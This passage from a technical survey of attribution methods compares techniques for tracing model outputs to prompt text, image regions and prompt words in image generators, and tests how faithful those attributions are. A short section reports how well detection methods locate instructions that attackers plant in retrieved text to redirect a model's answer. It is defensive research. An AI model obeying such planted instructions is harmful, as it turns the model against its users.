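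The rescaling assigns all the credit to the prompt, even for a fact that came from the model's training. Setting negative scores to zero avoids the problem that they can grow, change sign or cancel out as they pass through the graph, but it also hides any words that made the answer less likely. Errors in the underlying scores can still add up over a long chain.

### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

FlashTrace (2026) also follows the importance of prompt tokens through long responses. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with five older methods and their own on Qwen3-8B, using the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. They ranked the prompt's tokens and deleted them in order of importance. The scores below are lower if the reasoning and answer quickly became improbable:

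| Task | Removing tokens | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Looking up eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Following a variable through six steps | 0.458 | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Combining facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
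| Mathematics problems | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

FlashTrace beat both AttnLRP and the removal method on all 13 tasks. Its gains were large on tasks that involved following variables or combining facts, but small on mathematics. It often beat Information Flow Routes, the best of the older methods, only narrowly, and lost to it on one task. Because these experiments compare complete methods, they are weaker evidence than the CAGE experiments that tracing influence through the reasoning helps.

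DeltaTrace had the lowest score on ten of the tasks and FlashTrace on the other three. DeltaTrace explains the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, as in the span-level setting, instead of linking separate attributions. A passage can therefore score highly for its effect on the reasoning even if it made no difference to the conclusion.

DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the tokens in question replaced by a marker that normally ends a text. It then works backwards through the network to divide up the difference between the response's two log-probabilities. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs instead of gradients. For min(x, 5) between x = 0 and x = 8, that slope is 5/8, the same as the average gradient in Integrated Gradients, so DeltaTrace also avoids saturation here.

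When a model multiplies two quantities, DeltaTrace uses their averages to split the change in the product between them. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Because every step preserves the total, the tokens' scores add up to the measured difference. Scores can be negative for tokens that made the response less likely.

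DeltaTrace needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, even for a long response. On the six tasks that hide facts among distractors, it found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace. But its scores depend on the baseline, a prompt full of end markers, which is unlike the model's normal input.

### Models that return only text

If a model returns text without probabilities, one can still compare new answers with the original, but this takes many queries. Rezaee and colleagues' version of LIME used 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences.

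To avoid this, Rezaee and colleagues train a substitute, called a surrogate, on 20,000 queries to the closed model. The surrogate turns each sentence into a list of numbers and learns to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. Its training examples include real pairs, responses from people or other models, and prompt fragments paired with fragments of the wrong responses. The fragments force the surrogate to connect individual sentences. Without them, it relied too much on the closed model's style, including openings such as "Okay!".

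A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the response. It is trained so that the selected sentences fit the response sentence well and the remaining ones fit it badly, an objective that resembles the sum of sufficiency and necessity. After training, it explains new answers without further queries. The two networks together have about 181 million parameters, far fewer than the models they explain.

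The table gives the results for the biographies when the model wrote new ones and another model judged them. Higher is better:

| Way of selecting sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Surrogate method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME with new answers | 0.131 | 0.250 |

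The surrogate method performed almost as well as LIME without needing new queries. But asking Gemini 2.5 Flash which sentences mattered worked slightly better, and for Gemma, the model's explanations of its own answers worked best. The comparison is imperfect because the methods can select different numbers of sentences, and keeping more of the prompt usually makes the answer easier to reproduce. This probably explains part of the negative result for small random selections.

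Rezaee and colleagues calculate that training the surrogates takes as many queries as running LIME on 20 prompts, at 1,000 queries per prompt. Leave-one-out needs only about 16 queries for a prompt of 15 sentences, so it would take 1,250 prompts to use as many queries as the training. The surrogates are also specific to one model and task, so a new version of the closed model may require new training.

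A more basic limitation is that the surrogate mostly learns which sentences tend to go together, rather than how removing them affects the answer. It could select a passage on the right topic even if the model drew on a different one. This makes it less suitable for tracing a false claim, since an unusual error may not follow the patterns in the training examples. The test on the one closed model, GPT-4o mini, only compared the surrogate's selections with the judgements of other language models. The tests that removed sentences used open models.

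### Finding planted instructions

Attackers sometimes plant instructions in retrieved text to change the model's answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but recovering the exact planted words is harder. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested leave-one-out, Shapley values and a third attribution method on seven kinds of attack. The text these methods identified scored only 0.21 to 0.78 for overlap with the planted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method, built for this task, scored 0.94 to 0.98, partly because it looks directly for instructions and out-of-place text and so doesn't depend on whether the model followed the instructions.

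## Attribution when images are the input or the output

Researchers can study how a vision-language model describes a photograph by covering regions of the photograph and measuring the effect, much as they would remove passages from a text prompt. When a model generates an image from a prompt, the features are words, but the output is a grid of pixels with no obvious number to explain, so researchers have developed different methods for this case.

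### Searching a photograph with EAGLE

EAGLE is the method that Chen and colleagues used to trace a false snowboard to a surfboard. It can explain a single word of a response or a whole caption, in four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into about 64 superpixels.
2. Choose the words to explain and hold the text before each of them fixed.
3. Score a set of regions by its sufficiency plus its necessity, with both added up over the chosen words.
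4. Put all the regions in order by greedy search on this score.

Each of the 2,080 evaluations in EAGLE's search runs the model twice, once on the kept regions and once on the removed ones. EAGLE needs no backward passes, so it used 9 to 18 GB of memory on captions, while LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ used 29 to 97 GB.

Chen and colleagues tested it on captions for photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Insertion is the average probability of the caption's words as one restores regions in order of importance, so higher is better. Deletion is the average as one removes them in the same order, so lower is better. The table compares EAGLE with the better of LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ on each measure:

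| Model | Insertion, best rival | Insertion, EAGLE | Deletion, best rival | Deletion, EAGLE | Time, rivals | Time, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 15–36 s | 258 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 22–47 s | 418 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22–63 s | 436 s |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 40–54 s | 804 s |

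The reported average gains are 20.0% in insertion and 13.4% in deletion for captions, and 20.6% and 8.1% for MMVP, a set of questions about images. The caption figures cover every word, but the MMVP figures match the results for only those words that depended strongly on the image, meaning that masking the whole picture changed their score by more than 0.2. Over all the words of the MMVP answers, the average insertion gain on the same three models was only about 5%. Much of an answer follows from the question and from ordinary phrasing, so no choice of regions can affect it much.

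EAGLE also optimises nearly the same quantities that these tests measure. The Pointing Game is a more independent check. It counts how often the highest-scoring point for a word such as "boat" falls inside the box that annotators drew around the boat. EAGLE succeeded in 78% to 81% of cases on the four models, while the best rival on each model succeeded in 58% to 67%. However, a model might name a boat partly because of the water around it, and an attribution that correctly pointed to the water would fail this test.

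Some of the computation seems avoidable. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, dividing the picture into 36 regions instead of 64 cut the number of evaluations by about two thirds, to 666, while insertion fell only from 0.701 to 0.687 and deletion stayed almost the same. Dropping necessity from the score also barely affected insertion (0.698), but it worsened deletion from 0.460 to 0.525, so necessity is worth keeping when the goal is to find which regions a caption depends on.

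When a model hallucinates, EAGLE explains the answer it should have given. If the model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a snowboard, the search looks for regions that make "no" more likely and regions that make it less likely. By removing at most 10% of the regions, Chen and colleagues corrected slightly more than twice as many errors as with the best rival method. The cases suggest plausible causes, such as a reflective surface that looked like a phone screen, or a fork lying over a spoon that InternVL3.5 had failed to report. One case also shows that a model can treat the mask as part of the image. After the removal, Qwen2.5-VL reported a truck it had overlooked, but added that a large black shape, apparently edited into the photo, partly covered it.

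Several minutes per caption is too slow to follow a model's reasoning as it appears. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* moves the slow computation into training, as AT2 does for text. Its method groups image patches into 16 to 128 regions that tend to follow objects, blocks the model's attention to random sets of regions in 2,000 training examples, and learns to predict the effects from attention weights. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the method then took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens of reasoning, compared with 1.9 to 2.8 seconds for gradients, AttnLRP and a method based on internal activations. It scored 0.72 on predicting the effects of removal, about the same as AttnLRP (0.71) and far above plain attention weights (0.40). Random scores got 0.31, so the measure's useful range is narrower than it looks. The comparison did not include EAGLE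 or any other search method.

### Whether a word rests on the picture

The region that EAGLE ranks first for a word may still have had little effect, since a caption also contains words that the model would have written without the picture. Masking the whole picture and checking whether the word becomes less probable can help identify these words, but it can miss the picture's influence when the effects of different regions cancel out. If one region raises a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and another lowers it back to 0.6, the word is equally probable with the full picture and the masked one, even though both regions affected it.

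Chen and colleagues therefore follow the word's probability while they add regions in EAGLE's order. If pᵣ is the probability with the first r regions in place, the word's dependence on the picture is:

I = Σᵣ (pᵣ − lowest p)

A word that depends only on language habits keeps the same probability throughout and scores 0. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement uses a different formula, however, which adds up the distances below the highest probability. The two can disagree, as an invented example with four regions shows:

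| Word | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Above the lowest | Below the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| "banana" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| "a" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas separate "a" from the other two words, but they rank "cat" and "banana" in opposite orders. The first ranks words higher if they become probable early, and the second if they become probable late. Anyone using published scores of this kind needs to know which formula produced them.

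Both formulas also start with one region already in place. If that region alone raised "cat" from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability then stayed there, "cat" would score 0, just like "a". Starting from the fully masked picture would fix this. Such cases are probably rare with 64 small regions, and the measure is still a useful first check on whether a false word came from the image at all.

### One ranking for the image and the prompt

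EAGLE leaves the prompt in place, so it can assign credit only to the image. Yuan and colleagues' VTRACE, which is unrelated to the TRACE search, ranks image patches and prompt words together. In one case, image patches made up about a quarter of the top-ranked tenth of inputs under VTRACE, but almost none of it under earlier methods.

Several things seem to lower the attribution scores of image patches. A model's vectors for image patches share a large component, as do its vectors for words, so a raw score partly reflects whether the token is a patch or a word. Evidence in a picture also tends to be spread over many patches, each with a small effect. When a model writes out its reasoning, the words of that reasoning receive much of the credit that belongs to the image.

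VTRACE deals with the first problem by subtracting the average image patch vector from each patch's vector, and the prompt's average vector from each word's. It then measures how well each resulting vector aligns with the change that the attention layers make at a later token. It uses positive values as direct scores between pairs of tokens and sets negative values to zero.

VTRACE accounts for credit that passes through the reasoning by adding up all the paths from an input token to the response. The officer's cap, for example, reached the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Suppose the cap's direct score is 0.5 for each of these words and 0.05 for the answer, and each word has a score of 0.6 for the answer. A word in the question has a direct score of 0.4 for the answer and no other path to it.

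| Way of counting | Cap | Question word |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score only | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Strongest single path | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All paths | 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.4 |

The cap scores higher than the question word only when all the paths are counted. For longer reasoning, VTRACE sums over paths of every length, as CAGE does for text. But in CAGE each piece of text passes on exactly one unit of credit, whereas VTRACE divides the whole table of direct scores by its largest entry. VTRACE's totals can therefore grow with the number of paths, so they are suitable for ranking but can't be read as shares. The final score also counts paths that merely pass through a token, so if the question comes after the image in the prompt, a question word gets some credit for information it has taken in from the image.

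The last step is the rescaling that gives image and text their overall shares. These shares are Shapley values, with the image and the text as the two players. Suppose masking the image lowers the log-probability of the response by 2, masking the text lowers it by 5, and masking both lowers it by 6. Then:

Image: (2 + 6 − 5) / 2 = 1.5

Text: (5 + 6 − 2) / 2 = 4.5

The image should therefore have a quarter of the total. If the raw scores add up to 10 for the image and 90 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 3, which gives 30 and 90.

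VTRACE skips this step if either contribution is zero or negative. Suppose masking the image has no effect, and masking the text causes a drop of 5 whether or not the image is there. The image's contribution is then 0, but its patches keep their raw scores and may still rank highly. A hallucination that comes purely from learned language patterns could produce this result, so it helps to check both contributions before reading the ranking.

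Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of questions about diagrams, charts, photographs and visual puzzles, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. When image and text were ranked together, it beat all seven rival methods on every set. On average, its insertion score was 7.1% higher than the best rival's and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. Insertion improved most on MathVista, which has mathematical questions about images (from 0.574 to 0.647), and least on the general test MMStar (from 0.554 to 0.581). When only the image was ranked, the average improvements were 6.8% for insertion and 9.3% for deletion. The rescaling can't explain these improvements, because it doesn't change the order of the patches.

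VTRACE also did better on wrong answers, which matters for investigating errors. Its insertion score was 0.640, against 0.605 for the best competing method. It took about a quarter of a second per response, much faster than a search. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it computes its scores from attention and internal vectors rather than by removing individual patches. The tests also removed image regions by blurring them, which leaves large shapes visible, so they only partly show what happens when a region is completely removed.

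### Where a word shows up in a generated picture

Attribution for a generated image can identify which words of the prompt changed it, or where in the image a word shows up. If a user asks for a dog on a red sofa and gets a red dog, a map for "red" shows which parts of the image correspond to the word, but not whether the dog would have been another colour without it.

DAAM, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022, maps how much attention weight each word of a Stable Diffusion prompt receives across the picture. At each denoising step, every position in the unfinished picture takes in information from the prompt's words through attention, with a weight for each word. These weights form a small map for each word in each layer, with resolutions that differ between layers. DAAM enlarges the maps to the size of the picture and adds them up over all attention heads, layers and steps. Keeping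 only the positions whose total is at least, say, 40% of the highest gives an outline.

Tang and colleagues first considered gradients and removal. Gradients would have required a backward pass through all the steps for every pixel. In their pilot experiments, even small changes to the prompt produced very different pictures, so the effects of removal were hard to interpret.

A test of DAAM compared its maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 100 pictures generated from ordinary captions. The score was the area shared by the map and the outline, as a percentage of the area they covered together. For common objects, DAAM scored 64.8%, compared with 82.9% for a model trained to outline such objects and 20.4% for marking the whole picture. People also rated maps for other kinds of words, and on average judged those for verbs and adjectives to be close to "good".

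DAAM is still in use. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a tool that shows how the maps change from step to step. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* keeps the idea but gives more weight to the attention heads that respond most to the chosen concept.

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and image patches in one sequence, so the vectors for the words change along with the picture. The model's attention weights cover only the words in the prompt, and adding a word to get a map for it would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding extra "concept tokens" for single words such as "dragon" or "sky". These tokens receive information from the image and from each other but pass none to the image or the prompt, so the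 picture stays the same.

The method draws the map by comparing each image patch with each concept. It takes the dot product of their output vectors from the attention layers, rather than using the attention weights. The dot product is large when the vectors point in the same direction. The method then rescales each patch's scores to add up to 1 over all the concepts, so a map for "dog" depends on which other concepts the user listed.

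Helbling and colleagues measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines on two collections of photographs:

| Method | Photographs with one main object | Photographs with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM, on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 11.0% |
| FLUX's own attention weights | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| ConceptAttention, on FLUX | 71.0% | 51.4% |

### Why a good outline is not evidence of influence

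These results show that the maps are good at finding objects, but not that a word caused an object to appear. ConceptAttention shows the difference most clearly, because it gives the best outlines in the table even though its concept tokens, by design, cannot affect the picture. Helbling and colleagues also used real photographs in this test, adding noise to them and passing them through FLUX, so no prompt had produced the outlined objects.

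In the example of the red dog, a concept token for "red" would probably highlight the dog even if the user's prompt had never mentioned a colour. DAAM is closer to the generation process, because the attention weights it uses carry information from the words into the picture. But attention weights are an unreliable guide to influence in image generators, as they are in language models. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identified attention heads that attend to the prompt without a causal effect on the picture. Removing them reduced computation in the attention layers by 20% and lowered the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, by only 1.4 points.

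A correct map of a word's influence could also score badly when compared with an object's outline. When Tang and colleagues held the layout of a scene fixed and changed only an adjective, the entire picture changed, not just the object it described. If "red" affects the lighting and background as well as the sofa, an accurate map of its influence should cover most of the picture, but a comparison with the sofa's outline would count everything outside the sofa as an error.

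### Which words changed the picture

To find out whether "red" caused the dog's colour, one has to regenerate the picture without the word, from the same starting noise. Many generators also add fresh noise at every step, so one should either repeat that noise or use a deterministic sampler, which adds none. The score should measure the property in question, here whether the dog is red, because removing one word can change the whole scene. If the dog is red in four of five pictures with the word and in none of the five without it, the word almost certainly matters. If two of the five dogs are still reddish without it, part of the colour comes from what the model tends to draw anyway.

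Replacing a word is often cleaner than deleting it. *LOCUS* (2026) uses pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car" to study Janus-Pro-7B, which generates a picture as 576 tokens, row by row. It inserts the model's internal activations for one prompt into a run with the other, and measures at which points in the sequence the colour can still change. A change of colour counts only if the picture otherwise stays similar to the original, because a picture filled with plain blue would also pass a test for the colour blue.

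gSMILE is a more general method, which Dehghani applies to both language models and image editors. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the effects of removing words and gives more weight to shortened prompts that are closer to the original. It differs from LIME in using the Wasserstein distance both to compare prompts and to compare outputs. This distance measures how much mass would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Because gSMILE needs only prompts and outputs, Dehghani could apply it to GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 as well as to the image editors InstructPix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo.

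The experiments were small. Dehghani checked the stability of the scores on ten prompts, and measured how well the linear model matched the real one on a single prompt for each type of model, "What is the meaning of life?" for the language models and "Transform the weather to make it snowing" for the editors. Many of the tests used 30 shortened prompts. The editing instruction has seven words and therefore only 128 subsets, so running them all would avoid both the sampling error and the assumption that the words' effects are additive. The thesis shows that one procedure can run on both kinds of model, but gives little evidence of how reliable the scores are on longer prompts or more complicated edits.

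### Meaning that spreads to other tokens

Removing a word from the prompt is safer than removing its vector after text encoding, because the encoder may have moved the word's meaning to another token's vector. Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two tokens usually hold the meaning of a whole expression. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. The remaining tokens are largely redundant. When the researchers removed them from prompts that had worked, 98% of the images still matched the prompt, and the failure rate across all prompts fell from 16.5% to 13%.

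Scoring each token separately would give "Gate" nearly all the credit for the bridge in the image and "San" or "Bridge" almost none, although a reader would credit the whole name. Treating the name as one unit solves this problem. The position of the important token depends on the encoder. It is usually the last token of an expression in encoders that process text from left to right, but it can be any token of the expression in T5, the main encoder of FLUX. The CLIP encoder of SDXL-Turbo collects most of the prompt's meaning in a single special token, which leaves little to attribute to the words themselves.

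Meaning spreads between separate words less often, but the effect can be large. In the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the phrase "bus station" changes the encoding of "zebra", and FLUX draws a zebra crossing. Replacing only the vectors for "bus station" would leave the altered encoding of "zebra" in place, so the phrase could get no credit for an error it caused. Deleting "bus station" before encoding attributes the error correctly.

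Kaplan and colleagues confirmed that the encoder was the source of such errors. They collected 110 clear prompts that a generator had misread, encoded each misread phrase on its own, and put the result back into the encoded prompt. Misreadings fell from 94% to 14% in one version of FLUX and from 79% to 20% in another.

A word's meaning can even move into padding, the empty tokens that bring every prompt to the same length. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined six generators, using 500 prompts with ten random seeds each. The experiments kept either the prompt's own tokens or the padding, and replaced the rest with padding from an empty prompt. The results depended on how the generator was built:

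| Generators | What happens to padding | Effect on a word's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 and XL | The generator ignores it | None |
| LDM and LLaMA-UNet | The encoder writes the prompt's meaning into it | Replacing the word's vector leaves a copy of its meaning behind |
| FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 | It starts out empty but takes in information during generation | A map of attention to the word misses the part that passes through padding |

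In LLaMA-UNet, pictures made from padding alone matched the prompt better than pictures made from the prompt's own tokens. In FLUX, the effect was weaker and more stylistic. When the prompt described a raccoon asleep on a couch in a cosy living room, the padding produced a cosy-looking picture that did not match the rest of the description. FLUX's pictures from padding alone scored 0.72 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.91 for pictures from the prompt's tokens and 0.46 for pictures from an empty prompt.

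Other tokens that the user never typed can have a similar effect. *STEDiff* (2026) points out that the repeated end-of-text tokens after a prompt are so entangled that one cannot change a single concept in them separately. Some recent generators use a language model as their text encoder, which surrounds the prompt with formatting tokens. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, these tokens contain little of the prompt's meaning at first, but during generation they attract much of the image's attention and help maintain the identity of objects. They take this information from the unfinished image, not from the words. An attention map would therefore show strong links to tokens with no meaning of their own and weak links to the word that introduced the object.

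Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, try to prevent the spreading. Their generator receives each token's vector before it mixes with its neighbours, and it ignores padding. They also build the network so that its output is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, which yields a relevance percentage for each token. When the generator failed to draw a shark that the prompt asked for, "shark" had a relevance of only 0.18%, while "penguin" averaged 17% over the prompts that contained it. The weights still depend on the whole prompt, so a word can also influence the picture by changing the weights of other words, an effect its own percentage leaves out. The design also reduced the quality of the pictures, which were 64 by 64 pixels and came from a model trained on images of five kinds of object.

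## Testing whether an attribution is right

An attribution is faithful if it identifies what the model relies on, and plausible if it looks right to people. A heat map that covers the dog in a photograph is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the background. When a summary contains a false claim, a faithful attribution identifies the passage that led the model to write it, even if another passage resembles the claim more closely and so seems a more plausible source.

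Judging attributions by eye measures only how plausible they look. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though the detector has no access to the model.

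Researchers do not agree on a definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes two conditions. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, how the output responds to a chosen kind of change in the input, and the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of change. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and removal methods fail the second when the model was not trained on masked inputs. This standard is strict for ordinary models, and most tests check something narrower.

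### Insertion and deletion curves

The most common tests are the insertion and deletion scores already used for captions. Insertion adds features to an empty input one by one, starting with the top-ranked, and deletion removes them from the full input in the same order. Each score is the area under a curve of the model's output as the features are added or removed. A good ranking makes the output rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so the area should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

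For generated text, the score is usually the probability of the original response, adjusted for its length. Yuan and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens and convert the result back into a probability. A response of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

In the bridge example, Shapley values rank the passages A, B, C, D, and leave-one-out ranks them C, D, A, B, if we break ties alphabetically. The two rankings give these curves:

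| Passages restored or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5625 |
| Insertion, C, D, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5625 |
| Deletion, A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Deletion, C, D, A, B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5625 |

To get the area, we join the points with straight lines and give each step a width of one quarter. For example, the area for the first row is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.5625.

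Each ranking's top two passages are the other's bottom two, yet neither test distinguishes the rankings. With two passages restored, the answer has a probability of 0.6 under one ranking and 0.9 under the other, but the areas under the curves don't show this difference because they average over the whole curve. Someone who wants a list of two passages should therefore compare the curves at two passages instead of comparing the areas.

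The two tests can also contradict each other. Of all possible orders, A, C, D, B has the best insertion area, 0.6375, but the worst deletion area, also 0.6375. The order C, A, B, D has the best deletion area, 0.4125, but the worst insertion area. This happens because A and B duplicate each other. Restoring A first makes the answer fairly probable at once, but removing A first changes nothing while B remains. If a paper reports only one of the areas, the ranking that scores best in it may score worst on the other.

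Results also depend on how the test removes features, since models can behave oddly on masked inputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods on six language models, advises comparing deletion scores only when every method is tested with the same kind of removal. In language models, Rezaee and colleagues found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect whichever method chose them, which they attribute to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory. A flat deletion curve may therefore reflect what the model learned in training rather than a bad ranking.

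### Methods that optimise their own test

A method could try all 24 orders of the four passages and return the one with the largest insertion area. That order would be A, C, D, B, and it would beat both Shapley values and leave-one-out on the insertion test. Because the method selects for insertion area, this result would be guaranteed and would not be evidence that the ranking was faithful. The same order would come last on the deletion test.

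Real cases, such as EAGLE and the other greedy searches, are less extreme. VTRACE's rescaling also uses the quantity that its evaluation measures, the response's probability under masking. This probably matters little, because the rescaling barely changed VTRACE's insertion score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers use completeness to measure quality. Methods built to satisfy completeness pass automatically, although completeness is only weakly linked to faithfulness.

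A circular test can still support a narrow claim. If the aim is to find a few regions that keep a caption probable, a high insertion score shows that the search succeeded. The score is much weaker evidence that the model relied on those regions when given the whole picture. Testing with a different baseline from the one used in the search would help separate the two claims.

Comparisons are also more convincing when the new method doesn't search for a high score. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, adding CAGE's tracing to existing scores improved the result by 11% on average across two datasets and two models, with gains in all 40 comparisons. This doesn't show that the tests themselves are right.

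### A random ranking as a control

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in a popular test of attributions for language models. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than simply removing the top-scoring words, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the predictions change less whether or not the scores are accurate.

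On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while ordinary gradients kept 21 and attention weights kept 17. The random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, and every established method in the comparison had between 0.032 and 0.089, so all of them ranked below random guessing on this test.

Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 keep 41% of the words on average. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.1, keep 50% and leave the order unchanged. The researchers then compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

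After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, averaged over five datasets, but no method clearly won. When important words were removed, however, random scores got 0.499 on one model, the same as Integrated Gradients and slightly more than plain gradients (0.490), while the best method reached only 0.520. Most methods beat random scores only in tests that involved more than half of the words.

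Huang and Chan could not determine the reason. The models may need a lot of context before any word is useful, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. The second would matter most to users, who tend to look only at the top of the list. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did best on removal, but they acknowledge that its design suits their measure and may suit insertion and deletion curves less well.

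Other tests are so easy that mediocre methods do almost as well as good ones. Tan and colleagues tested whether altering the tokens that each method ranked highest would fix 60 mistakes by language models. Two versions of relevance propagation succeeded in all 60 cases, but plain gradients succeeded in 58.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to stop the unfamiliar look of masked pictures from distorting the result. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

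1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger drop means a better ranking.

The original network classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, but retraining on such pictures raised it to 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance and not from missing information.

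The researchers also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the four useful features at the bottom. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the test had removed 75% of the features and reached the useful ones.

Hooker and colleagues then tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients inside the network. All three did worse than a random ranking on three collections of photographs. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of each picture helped only if they squared the scores first or took their variance instead. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reported a poor result for Integrated Gradients on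 small photographs.

These results were influential, but ROAR has problems. It evaluates a ranking by training a different network, which may learn to use features that the original one did not use. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The test also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

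Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise the more basic objection that ROAR rewards a method for finding features that predict the label, which may not be the ones the model uses. Suppose an input has two features and the correct label always equals the first. A method that always ranks the first feature on top gets a perfect ROAR score without examining the model. If the model relies on the second feature, a faithful method ranks that one first and scores worse.

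To see whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more faithful. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. This is probably because blurring groups the removed pixels into compact areas. On photographs of birds, a new network still reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed area may also partly explain why those methods did well.

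### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. If an attribution depends on what a model has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output downwards, and compared the attribution maps before and after.

In a second version, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method produced the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map could not reflect any real connection between pictures and labels.

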